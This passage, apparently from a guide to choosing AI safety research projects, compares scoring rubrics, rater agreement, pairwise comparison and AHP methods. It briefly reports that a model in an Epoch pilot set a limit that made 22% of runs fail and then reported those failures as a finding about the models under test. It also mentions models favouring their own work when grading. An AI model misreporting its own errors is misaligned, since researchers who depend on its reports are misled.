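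The group should finish the criteria, rubrics and weights before anyone scores a project. Of the four invented projects, B comes first if nearly all the weight goes to impact, C if it goes to tractability, D if it goes to neglectedness and A if it goes to team fit. Anyone who sees the totals before the weights are fixed can find a plausible reason to choose weights that favour the project they already wanted.

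Each person then scores all four projects on one criterion before moving to the next. Someone who gives project B all its scores at once is more likely to let a general impression of B influence each score, which is the halo effect that MATS found in its mentors' ratings. Scoring one criterion at a time also helps the rater keep the same rubric in mind for every project.

Every score needs a reason and a range. For project B's tractability, one researcher might write "2, could be 1 to 4: nobody knows how to confirm that the pattern is deception". The reason lets the other raters see whether they disagree with her about a fact. The range shows them whether she would defend the 2 or only wrote it to fill the cell.

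They should do all this without seeing each other's scores. Suppose the other two give B a 2 and a 6 for tractability. Perhaps the person who gave the 6 thought the project only had to find a suspicious pattern, not confirm that it is deception, and will lower the score after five minutes of discussion. If that person had spoken first in a meeting, the group might have settled on a 4 without anyone noticing the misreading.

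The conversation should start with the widest gaps. For funders with hundreds of applications, Giraudeau, Leyrat and colleagues (2011), in *Peer Review of Grant Applications*, proposed a way to pick out the ones whose ratings diverge enough to need discussion. It builds on the intraclass correlation, a standard measure of agreement:

ICC = variance between proposals ÷ (variance between proposals + variance between raters of the same proposal)

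A value of 1 means raters of the same proposal always agree, and 0 means the scores contain no information about differences between proposals. With 48 scores, three people can find the gaps by eye.

An afternoon is enough to score four projects. At five minutes a cell, each person needs 80 minutes, and another hour covers the cells where their scores differ most. At that pace, a longlist of forty ideas would take each person more than 13 hours, so the longlist must be scored much more quickly and the slow scoring saved for the few ideas that make the shortlist.

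The person who proposed a project usually knows the most about it and most wants it chosen. The other raters should hear what that person knows, and an outsider's scores are useful for comparison.

### How far reviewers of research agree

Studies of grant review suggest that the three scorers will disagree a lot and that choosing different people wouldn't help much. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They looked at the reviewers' similarity, experience and expertise, the research area, the application, the depth of the review and changes over time. Several of these had a statistically significant association with agreement, but most effects were small.

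Agreement also depends on how good the application is. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers scored applications on a scale where 1.0 is excellent, and the analysts drew a hypothetical funding line at 2.0. The pairs agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top ones. Pairs with more expertise agreed no more often.

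Part of this comes from the unequal score ranges. Fundable scores run only from 1.0 to 1.9 and the rest from 2.0 to 5.0, so a small difference can push a top application out of the fundable range but won't change the category of a poor one. The reviewers' raw scores actually differed more on the poor applications. The same effect still applies to a longlist, so quick scores should be fairly good at removing the weak ideas but bad at choosing among the last few.

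Agreement was very high, however, for a large set of European Union research grants, according to *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*. Experts, almost always three per proposal, scored each one separately and then met to agree on a score. One explanation in the paper is that the proposals were good and the competition stiff. If so, the experts may all have given high marks, which brings the scores close together without making it any clearer which proposal is best.

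The evidence closest to the three researchers' situation comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study in which ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged 135 project proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Four researchers independently scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence. They then discussed the proposals in pairs and revised their scores.

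Baig and colleagues checked how often researchers in one pair preferred the same proposal as researchers in the other pair. Before the discussions, they agreed 53% of the time, about what chance would produce. They agreed 68% of the time on judgments that a researcher made with strong confidence after discussion.

Discussion alone didn't produce that gain. Across all levels of confidence, agreement after discussion was 49%. It rose only for the strongly confident judgments, from 59% to 68%, and each of those figures is based on fewer than 80 comparisons. This fits the earlier studies that the Marie Curie paper cites, in which discussion increased agreement within a panel but didn't make the final score more reliable.

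The gap between two scores was more informative. When a strongly confident researcher's overall scores for two proposals differed by at least two points out of five, agreement rose from 68% to 83%, though this comes from fewer than 20 pairs. For proposals that answered different questions, which gave many more pairs, agreement rose from 64% to 79%.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that raters spent about ten minutes reading and discussing each proposal, which the commenter thought was too little to form a considered opinion. That seems right, and proposals written by a single model may also be more alike than those on a real longlist. Researchers who spend an afternoon on four projects should do better than 53%.

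Baig and colleagues also transcribed the discussions and classified the causes of disagreement. The last column of the table is a suggestion for a group that scores its own projects.

| Cause of disagreement | Share | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Talking |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | A clearer plan |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% | A tighter definition of the criterion |
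| One researcher didn't know of earlier work | 9% | A literature search |
| They expected a technique, or future AI systems, to behave differently | 23% | A short trial, if anything |
| They valued importance, tractability and novelty differently, or combined them differently | 21% | Agreeing on weights and a formula first |
| Other reasons | 19% | – |

A weighted factor model should deal with much of the 21%, because the group argues about weights once instead of once per project. The 23% is harder to deal with, because two people who expect different things of a technique may both be reasonable. If they talk until they give the same number, they have only hidden the uncertainty. *Registered report protocol*, the plan for the Norwegian study, describes some disagreement as desirable, since no reviewer knows a whole field and each brings different expertise. The group should therefore keep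 the individual scores next to the average.

### How many raters a ranking needs

Health researchers have mostly dealt with disagreement by adding raters. They rank research questions with the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) method. According to *Setting health systems research priorities for Afghanistan*, which applies the method, teams have used it more than 100 times. A working group sets the scope and criteria, then the weights. Experts propose questions and score them against the criteria, and the organisers calculate a priority score and a measure of agreement for each one.

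The scorers work separately, usually online. According to Part IV of *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, a series of papers, a crowd's opinion should be useful when its members have private information, don't influence each other, and are diverse enough to draw on local knowledge, and when there is a way to combine their answers. Three researchers who share an office can combine their answers in a spreadsheet, but they have probably read the same papers and heard each other's views many times.

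According to *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)*, a common criticism of the method was that another group of experts would have produced a substantially different ranking. To test this, Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016), in part VI of the CHNRI series, drew samples of 15 to 90 people from the 91 scorers in an earlier exercise to see how stable their collective opinion was. *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness*, a later exercise with 42 scorers, cites past experience and simulations that show considerable convergence once 40 or more experts score. Convergence means that similar experts would give a similar ranking, which could still be wrong.

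The pandemic exercise also used a measure of agreement that counts every answer rather than only the most common one. If p₁ to pₖ are the shares of scorers who gave each answer, it is the exponential of the negative entropy:

Agreement = exp(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₖ ln pₖ)

The result is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and 1/k if they split evenly among k answers. If two of the three researchers agree and one differs, it is 0.53, whether their scores are 2, 2 and 3 or 2, 2 and 9. On a ten-point scale, the difference between the highest and lowest score is therefore more useful.

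A rough calculation shows what three raters can and can't do. Suppose each person's score in each cell has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Under the original weights, the error in one person's total for a project has a standard deviation of

1.5 × √(0.40² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.20²) = 0.80

Averaging over n raters divides the standard error of a project's score by √n, and comparing two projects multiplies it by √2. The gap between two projects has a standard error of 0.65 with three raters and 0.18 with forty. Project A leads D, the lowest-ranked project, by 0.75, so three raters can hardly be sure that A is better. A leads C by only 0.05, and the group would need about 2,000 raters for that lead to reach two standard errors. Running both projects would take less time than collecting that many ratings.

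In practice, raters also share some errors because they have read the same misleading paper or overlooked the same obstacle. Extra raters don't average those errors out, so recruiting a few people from outside the group probably helps more than several from inside it.

### The IAPS survey of research priorities

The largest attempt to score AI safety research in this way is the *Expert Survey* by Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and elsewhere. They divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and chose example papers for each. They then invited 515 researchers, starting with those who wrote the example papers. Fifty-three took part and gave 546 assessments, about ten per respondent and five per area.

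Respondents chose the fields they knew and rated their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The importance statement was that "resolving the core challenges of this sub-area" and putting the solutions into practice "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that spending about $10 million more on the area within two years "would lead to significant, measurable advancements" on its underlying challenges.

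IAPS multiplied each area's mean importance by its mean tractability and called the product "promise". It left out 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either question, so the ranking covers 76. The table shows the top five areas and some lower ones whose order changes if the two means are added instead of multiplied.

| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise | Rank | Sum | Rank by sum |
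|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 | 1 | 9.25 | 1 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 | 2 | 9.00 | 2= |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 | 3 | 9.00 | 2= |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 | 4 | 8.89 | 4 |
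| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 | 5 | 8.75 | 5 |
| Safety when several agents interact | 4.57 (7) | 3.86 (7) | 17.63 | 11 | 8.43 | 12 |
| How language models reason, and its limits | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) | 17.50 | 12 | 8.50 | 9= |
| Supply-chain integrity | 4.57 (7) | 3.00 (6) | 13.71 | 41 | 7.57 | 33= |
| Access control | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 | 44 | 7.50 | 36= |

The top five keep their order under adding, apart from one tie. The first outright reversal comes at ranks 11 and 12, and further down the list adding lifts two areas of computer security by eight places. A bit of algebra shows why the rules part there. For importance I and tractability T,

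I × T = ((I + T) ÷ 2)² − ((I − T) ÷ 2)²

If two areas have the same sum, the product is higher for the one with the more even scores. Access control has the largest gap between its two means, 2.00, yet its product is only 1 point lower, out of a possible 25, than even scores with the same sum would give. In the invented example, B's scores of 9 and 2 are much further apart, so the choice of rule matters more. The survey's means are close together partly because averaging over several people moves each mean towards the middle.

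The number of raters matters much more here than the formula. The top-ranked area's perfect importance score came from only three people. If one of them had answered "neutral" instead of "strongly agree", its promise score would have been 18.42, and the area would have dropped from first to sixth.

Nine raters scored oversight of agents, and their agreement was among the closest in the survey, with a variance of 0.50 for importance and 0.44 for tractability. If the errors in the two means are independent, the area's promise score of 19.70 has a standard error of about 1.4. Two standard errors either side gives a range from about 17 to 22.5, which includes roughly the top sixteen areas. IAPS advises treating the results as directional, and they are best used to judge whether an area belongs near the top or near the bottom.

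Some of the means also hide disagreement between raters. Twelve people rated the tractability of "building verifiable and robust AI architectures", with a mean of 3.33 and a standard deviation of 1.7. If they had split evenly between 1 and 5, the standard deviation would have been 2.1. Many of these experts hold strong and opposite views, rather than agreeing that the area is middling. The spread was similar among the seven people who rated the importance of feature and circuit analysis, which is probably the interpretability work closest to project B.

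The survey's scores are also hard to compare across areas because respondents rated the areas they knew. Different people therefore scored different areas, and a generous group of raters could raise the scores of a whole area. People may also overrate their own work, which IAPS couldn't check because the answers were anonymous. IAPS reports that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable and interprets this as broad optimism, but most people would probably say the same of their own specialty.

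Respondents answered between 21 December 2024 and 4 March 2025. Their tractability ratings describe what money could buy over two years, and that period is almost over. IAPS noted at the time that new kinds of reasoning model had already raised fresh problems.

Since then, AI models have become much better at doing parts of the research. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) estimate in *TasteVal* that the best models' efficiency at choosing experiments has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Baig and colleagues write that efforts to automate research mostly focus on work with clear measures of success, such as mathematics and software engineering. Tractability has probably risen most where a computer can check the result. That makes formal verification of AI systems, which means proving mathematically that a system behaves as specified, a good candidate for a new rating. It ranked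 54th, with a tractability of 3.09. Tractability has probably risen less in areas where the hard part is persuading companies to change how they work.

The three researchers should apply the same reasoning to their own table. If AI agents can now do most of the coding for projects A and C, the group may finish either one early, and any tractability score they were given last year will be too low.

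### Two lists instead of one product

*Introducing AI Security Priorities*, from the AI security company Irregular, presents a 2026 agenda that the company wrote with the research organisation RAND and others, drawing on more than 20 experts. The agenda lists the ten most important priorities separately from the ten most cost-effective, rather than combining importance with tractability.

The most cost-effective priorities are foundations the field lacks: shared resources, assessment protocols and incident response practices. The most important priorities tend to need partnerships between AI companies and governments, or deep technical research. One example is making confidential computing, which protects data and models while they are being processed, practical enough for wide adoption. Many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out.

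The IAPS respondents rated confidential computing similarly, at 4.57 for importance and 3.43 for tractability. It ranked 23rd when the two scores were multiplied. IAPS worried that its ranking would cause readers to overlook such areas, so it published a separate table of those with the widest gaps between the two scores. For several of them, it recommended larger programmes lasting two to five years.

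Separate lists for importance and cost-effectiveness suit readers with different resources. A government can start from importance, because it may be able to pay for work that a small team can't attempt. The three researchers have only six months, so cost-effectiveness is the better guide for them, and a test set like project A looks more like a shared resource than a deep technical programme. The drawback is that two lists leave the trade-off to the reader. A group that has to pick one project still needs a way to combine the columns, though it should show them beside the total.

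### AI models as raters

An AI model could serve as an extra rater and score forty ideas in minutes, but the models Baig and colleagues tested matched safety researchers' preferences less often than other researchers did. The test used 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher had strongly and confidently preferred one of the two. Other researchers agreed with those preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and nearly all the others were within the range of random guessing.

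The errors followed patterns that a user can partly correct. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the research question, although their instructions told them not to. Hiding the question improved their accuracy by 17 percentage points, though on only 18 pairs. Fable 5 reached 69% on the pairs whose proposals answered different questions, and did better with more time to reason.

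These results date from August 2026, and Anthropic has released newer versions of Fable since. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that the test scores models against experts' preferences rather than against how the research turned out. A model with better judgment than the experts would therefore lose marks where it disagreed with them.

Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn, the author of the eleven heuristics for choosing projects described earlier, measured outcomes instead. They gave each model eight open-ended tasks from AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist malicious prompts. The model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. Every run used the same coding agent, to separate choosing experiments from programming. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip.

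Twenty-four human experts did the tasks using the same coding agent, and the best human attempt on each task set the standard. If that attempt took 40 chip-hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 very likely beat the human standard, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

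This result is striking, but it is much weaker evidence about choosing a project than about running one. The research problem was fixed in advance, and the tasks were easy to check and gave quick feedback. Choosing among projects A to D means judging which problem is worth six months of work, when the feedback may take years.

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar divide in political science. They asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics, and graders blindly compared the proposals with condensed versions of papers by the political scientist Jim Snyder. The graders preferred the research designs of nearly all the 2026 models to Snyder's, but often found the models' questions less valuable. The human graders showed no consistent agreement about which questions were good, so it isn't clear whether a model could have outscored Snyder on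 that criterion or what a higher score would have meant.

Models also do less well on open-ended work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on its staff's regular tasks, and the best two met 65% of the items in the rubrics for human work. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported the failures as a finding about the models under test. In a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including newer versions of the best two, met the standard for employees. Models may look so much stronger on TasteVal because its tasks come with a score to improve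 and a competent agent to write the code.

A model may also favour its own ideas when it judges them, and greater general ability may not fix this. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that more advanced models are no less biased towards their own work and can be more so.

Agreement between a model and a group of experts is also weaker evidence than it looks. In the pandemic exercise, the organisers compared their 42 experts' priorities with ChatGPT's and took the match as support for their conclusions. But ChatGPT learned from text that includes the experts' own papers, so its priorities were hardly independent of theirs.

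For now, a model is more useful to the three researchers for criticizing plans than for scoring them. It can look for earlier work that they missed, list the steps in a plan that have no known method, and point out where two researchers seem to have read the same plan differently. Those tasks address several of the causes of disagreement in the TASTE discussions, and a person can check the answers. If the group wants scores from a model, it should show the model the projects in more than one order, avoid having a model score proposals it wrote, and record the scores in a separate column, excluded from the average.

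## Comparing projects with a baseline or in pairs

To score project B's tractability, the three researchers have to decide whether it deserves a 2 or a 3. Judging whether A is more tractable than B is easier and may also be more accurate. In an experiment described in *The Pugh Controlled Convergence method* (Frey, Herder and colleagues, 2008), people judging the lengths of lines were roughly half as error-prone when they compared two lines directly as when they placed each line on a continuous scale. Research projects are much harder to judge than lines, so the advantage may be smaller, but the result is a reason to consider methods that need no absolute scores.

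### The Pugh matrix

The Pugh matrix compares every option with a single baseline. Stuart Pugh developed it in the 1980s for choosing between engineering designs. The Institute for Manufacturing's *Controlled convergence* gives these steps:

1. Choose one option as the baseline, or "datum".
2. On each criterion, mark every other option + if it is better than the baseline, − if it is worse and S if it is about the same.
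3. For each option, subtract the number of minuses from the number of pluses.
4. Drop the hopeless options, and improve or combine the others.
5. Repeat with one of the stronger options as the new baseline.

The table shows the results of applying the first three steps to the invented example, once with project A as the baseline and once with project C. Any difference in score counts as better or worse.

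| Baseline | Project | Impact | Tractability | Neglectedness | Team fit | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B: interpretability method | + | − | + | − | 0 |
| A | C: replication | − | + | + | − | 0 |
| A | D: oversight theory | + | − | + | − | 0 |
| C | A: truthful-reasoning test set | + | − | − | + | 0 |
| C | B: interpretability method | + | − | − | − | −2 |
| C | D: oversight theory | + | − | + | − | 0 |

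With A as the baseline, all four projects tie. With C as the baseline, B drops out of the tie and the other three still tie, although B's scores are the same in both comparisons. B beats A on neglectedness by two points and loses to C by one, but the matrix counts both differences equally.

The signs also leave out the size of each difference. B trails A by five points on tractability and gets one minus, while D leads A by one point on impact and gets one plus. Weighting the signs doesn't fix this. With A as the baseline and the group's original weights, B and D would each net +0.10 and C would net −0.20, so D would tie for first even though it comes last in the weighted sum.

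The result also depends on which differences the group marks as S. Frey and colleagues reserve + and − for clear differences. If the group marks a one-point gap as S, C nets +1 against A, B nets 0 and D nets −1. With C as the baseline, all the others net −1. This small change in the marking rule breaks the tie, and C wins from either baseline.

The choice of baseline can change which option wins if users pick the winner by net count. *Pugh Controlled Convergence and Social Choice Theory* (2019) goes through all possible rankings of the options on each criterion, for a range of table sizes. In a typical application, the chosen option depends on the baseline or is incorrect in about a third of cases. The Institute for Manufacturing tells users that it doesn't matter which option they choose as the baseline, though an existing product can help, but that advice is wrong when they use net counts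 to pick a winner.

Frey and colleagues answer this kind of criticism by pointing out that Pugh never meant the counts to pick a winner. The first round should remove weak options and show the team what to investigate or improve. In their simulations, a weak baseline mostly slowed this process and left more options to consider. They recommend a strong, well-understood baseline, such as the market leader. For the three researchers, that could be the project they would choose if they had to decide now.

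They also describe a gyroscope design team that started with 15 designs and 18 criteria. After the first round, the team modified design 12 to fix one of its weaknesses. The new version won after two more rounds, perhaps because it had no minuses left, although another design had more pluses.

The researchers could try the same with A and C. Suppose they replicated a published result about whether models report their reasoning truthfully, then released the materials as a test set. If this project scored 6 for impact, 8 for tractability, 6 for neglectedness and 8 for fit, it would dominate A and make one of the hard trade-offs unnecessary. But it requires a suitable published result, and we'll assume the group looks for one and finds none.

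Frey and colleagues' simulations suggest that combining designs matters more than the decision rule. When the simulated team created new designs between rounds, its final choice was on average better than the best original design, even when the experts' errors were as large as the real differences between designs. But this result follows largely from the model's assumption that a combined design gets the better of the two original designs' scores on every criterion, which is rarely true of research projects. Without new designs, and with equally large errors in both methods, the Pugh matrix performed about as well as a weighted sum.

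The rule for disagreements is useful whether or not the counts are. If team members still disagree about a cell after discussing it, they enter S and look for more information instead of voting. A question mark would be better, because S also means that everyone agrees the options are similar.

### Comparing whole projects in pairs

A group can also skip the criteria and ask each researcher which of two projects they would rather do. Four projects make six pairs, so three researchers make 18 judgments. Suppose one ranks the projects A, C, B, D and another ranks them C, A, D, B. The third, who believes in the interpretability method, ranks them B, A, D, C. Each row below shows how many researchers preferred that project to the one in the column.

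| | A | C | B | D | Total wins | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: truthful-reasoning test set | – | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 2.69 |
| C: replication | 1 | – | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1.21 |
| B: interpretability method | 1 | 1 | – | 2 | 4 | 0.83 |
| D: oversight theory | 0 | 1 | 1 | – | 2 | 0.37 |

The strengths come from the Bradley-Terry model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who worked on chess in the 1920s. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Each item i has a positive strength vᵢ, and the chance that i beats j is

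P(i beats j) = vᵢ ÷ (vᵢ + vⱼ)

The model assumes that odds multiply. If people prefer A to C at odds of 2 to 1, and C to D at 3 to 1, they should prefer A to D at 6 to 1.

To recover the strengths from the judgments, one looks for the values that make the observed wins most likely. Zermelo's procedure starts by giving every project a strength of 1, then repeatedly replaces each strength with

new vᵢ = Wᵢ ÷ [sum over the other projects j of nᵢⱼ ÷ (vᵢ + vⱼ)]

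Here Wᵢ is the number of wins for project i, and nᵢⱼ is how many times people compared i with j. In the first round, A gets 7 ÷ (3/2 + 3/2 + 3/2) = 1.56 and D gets 2 ÷ 4.5 = 0.44. The numbers settle after more rounds. Only their ratios matter, so the table scales them to a geometric mean of 1. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) gives a variant that can be over a hundred times faster, though neither version takes noticeable time for four projects.

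The model estimates a 69% chance that a researcher prefers A to C, since 2.69 ÷ (2.69 + 1.21) = 0.69. A comes first even though only one researcher put it at the top, because the other two put it second. But eighteen judgments are very few, and if one researcher changed their mind about A and C, the two projects would tie on six wins each.

A project's strength measures how reliably people prefer it, not how much better it is. If all three people thought A was very slightly better than the other projects, A would win every comparison and its estimated strength would be infinite. Newman shows that the procedure fails in such cases. It also fails when one person ranks the projects consistently, since the top project never loses. Newman's remedy is to assume beforehand that a project's chance of beating an average one is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This has the same effect as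 giving every project one extra win and one extra loss against an imaginary average project.

A small group usually doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model. When people compare every pair of projects equally often, ranking the projects by the model's estimated strengths gives the same order as counting their wins. Shah and Wainwright (2015) prove in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* that counting wins identifies the top items as well as any method can, up to a constant factor, without assuming that the model is true.

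The Bradley-Terry model is more useful when some pairs are missing, because counting wins then overrates a project that was compared only with weak ones. According to *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026), the model's estimates for a fixed set of items approach their true strengths as the number of comparisons grows, as long as a chain of comparisons connects every pair of items. The group could therefore skip comparing A with D if other comparisons link them.

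### The analytic hierarchy process

Saaty's analytic hierarchy process keeps the criteria and asks how many times better one option is than another on each of them. The method works as it does for weights, except that the rows and columns are now projects. Suppose the researchers give these answers for impact:

| Impact | B | D | A | C | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: interpretability method | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.44 |
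| D: oversight theory | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.24 |
| A: truthful-reasoning test set | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.22 |
| C: replication | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.10 |

The group makes one such table per criterion, multiplies each project's shares by the criterion weights and adds the results.

The answers here are slightly inconsistent. D and A are equal, so D should also be twice as good as C, but the group said three times. Saaty's consistency check measures this with the table's largest eigenvalue, λ, which equals the number of options n when the answers fit together perfectly and is larger otherwise. The consistency ratio is

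CR = [(λ − n) ÷ (n − 1)] ÷ R

where R is the average value of the expression in brackets for tables of the same size filled in at random. For four options, R is about 0.90. The usual rule accepts ratios up to 0.10. In this table λ is 4.02, so the ratio is about 0.01. If someone had accidentally entered C as four times better than B, it would have been close to 0.5. The check catches slips and muddled thinking, but a group with consistently wrong beliefs about impact would pass it.

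### Rank reversal

Belton and Gear (1983) raised the best-known objection to the method in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies*. They found that adding a copy of the leading option can put a different option first. This can also happen in the invented example. Suppose the researchers' answers match the ratios of their original scores, so A's impact is 6/4 = 1.5 times C's, and they keep the original weights. Then someone suggests a second replication that is as good as C on every criterion.

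| Project | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|
| C: replication | 0.267 | 0.205 |
| A: truthful-reasoning test set | 0.265 | 0.209 |
| B: interpretability method | 0.241 | 0.198 |
| D: oversight theory | 0.227 | 0.183 |
| Second replication | – | 0.205 |

C led before and A leads after, although nobody changed any judgment about either project.

This happens because the shares on each criterion must add up to one. The second replication scores 9 for tractability and 4 for impact, so it raises the sum of the tractability scores by 41% and the sum of the impact scores by 15%. Every existing project's tractability share shrinks more than its impact share, which hurts C most. The stated weights are still 0.40 and 0.25, but a point of tractability now counts for less relative to a point of impact. Z-scores had a similar problem when a weak project E joined the table.

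Adding an option that isn't a copy can also change the ranking. *Relative Priority Shifts and Rank Reversals in AHP* (Schoner, 1991) starts with two options, A and B, tied at 0.50, then adds a third that equals B on one of two criteria and is worse on the other. A then beats B by 23/60 to 21/60.

Saaty, in *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory*, replies that rankings sometimes ought to reverse. In one of his examples, a woman likes two hats equally, then discovers that the shop has a second copy of one. She buys the other because she doesn't want to meet someone wearing the same hat. In another example, Jack is more valuable to a company than Susan because only he has computer skills. The company then hires John, who also has them, and Susan becomes more valuable than Jack.

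These reversals are reasonable, but they don't justify the one in the table. In Saaty's calculation for the hats, rareness is a separate criterion, and the judgment on it changes from 1:1 to 6:1 when the copy appears. Schoner accepts reversals that come from new information or changed judgments, but objects to those that happen when all the judgments stay the same. He argues that anyone who cares about scarcity should make it a criterion.

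Jack loses value because the company actually hires John, whereas the second replication is only an idea on a list. A group that will do only one project therefore has no reason to rate C lower because the list includes a similar one. If the group were choosing several projects, the second replication might well add less once the group had chosen the first.

To prevent reversals, Saaty also offers the option of dividing each score by the best score on that criterion instead of by the sum. With the original four projects, A then leads C by 0.736 to 0.734, and the second replication changes nothing. The divisors have to stay fixed, though, or a new project that beats the old best on some criterion could still change the ranking. He also allows users to rate each option against a fixed standard, which amounts to scoring with a rubric.

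Schoner would instead tie the weights to actual options. In one of his methods, the user judges how many times more project A's impact is worth than its tractability, which puts both criteria in the same units. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* takes a middle position, arguing that rank reversal doesn't by itself invalidate AHP but that users need to identify the situations it suits. It doesn't seem to suit choosing one project from a list that is still growing.

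### Sempere's experiments

In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), Nuño Sempere asked six effective-altruism researchers to value 15 pieces of research, ranging from a comment on the EA Forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. Using an app that showed two items at a time, they estimated how many times as valuable one was as the other. Each researcher spent one to two hours on this.

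The evaluators agreed fairly well on the order of the items, but their numbers differed widely. The gap between the most and least valuable item was a factor of about 100,000 for Fin Moorhouse (5.1 orders of magnitude) and about 4 trillion for Gavin Leech (12.6). The average gap was 7.6 orders of magnitude.

People also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin's comparisons of neighbouring items implied that one piece was 2 × 100 × 2 = 400 times as valuable as another, but when he compared the two directly he said 33 times. Leech was trying to be consistent, but one of his ratios came out as either 10 or 50,000, depending on which comparisons were used to calculate it.

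Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, reanalysed the data with a regression on the logarithms of the answers:

log(stated ratio of i to j) = log vᵢ − log vⱼ + error

The standard deviation of the error measures how inconsistent a person is. For five of the six people it was between 0.86 and 1.04, so a typical answer was off by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. Leech's was 2.22, or a factor of about 9, but it dropped to 0.87 when Moss removed four outlying answers.

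Moss was impressed by how closely the six researchers agreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.70 overall, and pairs of them scored between 0.40 and 0.91. Sempere was disappointed by much the same data. Both reactions make sense, because this measure rises when the items differ enormously, and almost anyone would rank information theory above a forum comment. Four projects that have passed a first cut are much closer together, so an error by a factor of 2.4 could easily reverse their order.

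Moss advises people not to aim for consistency. An answer derived from earlier ones adds no new information, and the regression can average independent answers even if they contradict each other. He would even ask the same question twice, some time apart.

Sempere's follow-up, *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (2022), is closer to the group's problem. Six researchers valued nine AI safety grants using both the app and a tree in which they compared grants with a reference grant in the same category. A researcher's 90% ranges for the same grant often didn't overlap between the two methods.

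After an hour's discussion, the researchers' final ranges mostly overlapped. As Sempere acknowledges, this is weak evidence of accuracy, since social pressure can also produce overlap. Some ranges were also so wide that they were almost certain to overlap with others, such as one researcher's range of 0.1 to 1,000 for a single grant. By the end, the researchers had stopped comparing pairs and were dividing about 100 units of value among the grants, which some found less painful.

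The whole exercise took 2.6 to 4.9 hours of work per grant. Sempere would use these methods for quick evaluations and for finding disagreements. For important decisions, he prefers to model step by step how a project leads to impact, because others can then challenge each step.

### When to compare and when to score

The main limit on pairwise comparison is the number of pairs. A list of n projects has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the list roughly quadruples the work. The table shows how many judgments each person makes, assuming four criteria.

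| Projects | Scores | Pugh matrix, one round | All pairs | Sorting in pairs, at most | Analytic hierarchy process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 12 | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| 10 | 40 | 36 | 45 | 25 | 186 |
| 15 | 60 | 56 | 105 | 45 | 426 |
| 40 | 160 | 156 | 780 | 177 | 3,126 |

The last column includes six comparisons between criteria. Sorting in pairs means merge sort, the procedure in Sempere's app, which skips comparisons whose result follows from earlier ones. This saves a lot of time, but one mistaken answer can put a project in the wrong place. The app also never allows circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, so it can't reveal them. With forty ideas, the group should compare only those that pass the quick scoring.

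For four projects, comparing all six pairs is quicker than scoring and needs no rubric. It also lets people use knowledge that none of the criteria covers. It is a good choice when the group can't agree on what a 6 for impact means, or when the projects are so similar that they would all get the same score under a rubric. But a preference for A over C doesn't include the reasons for it, so if two researchers disagree, they have to go back to the criteria to find out why.

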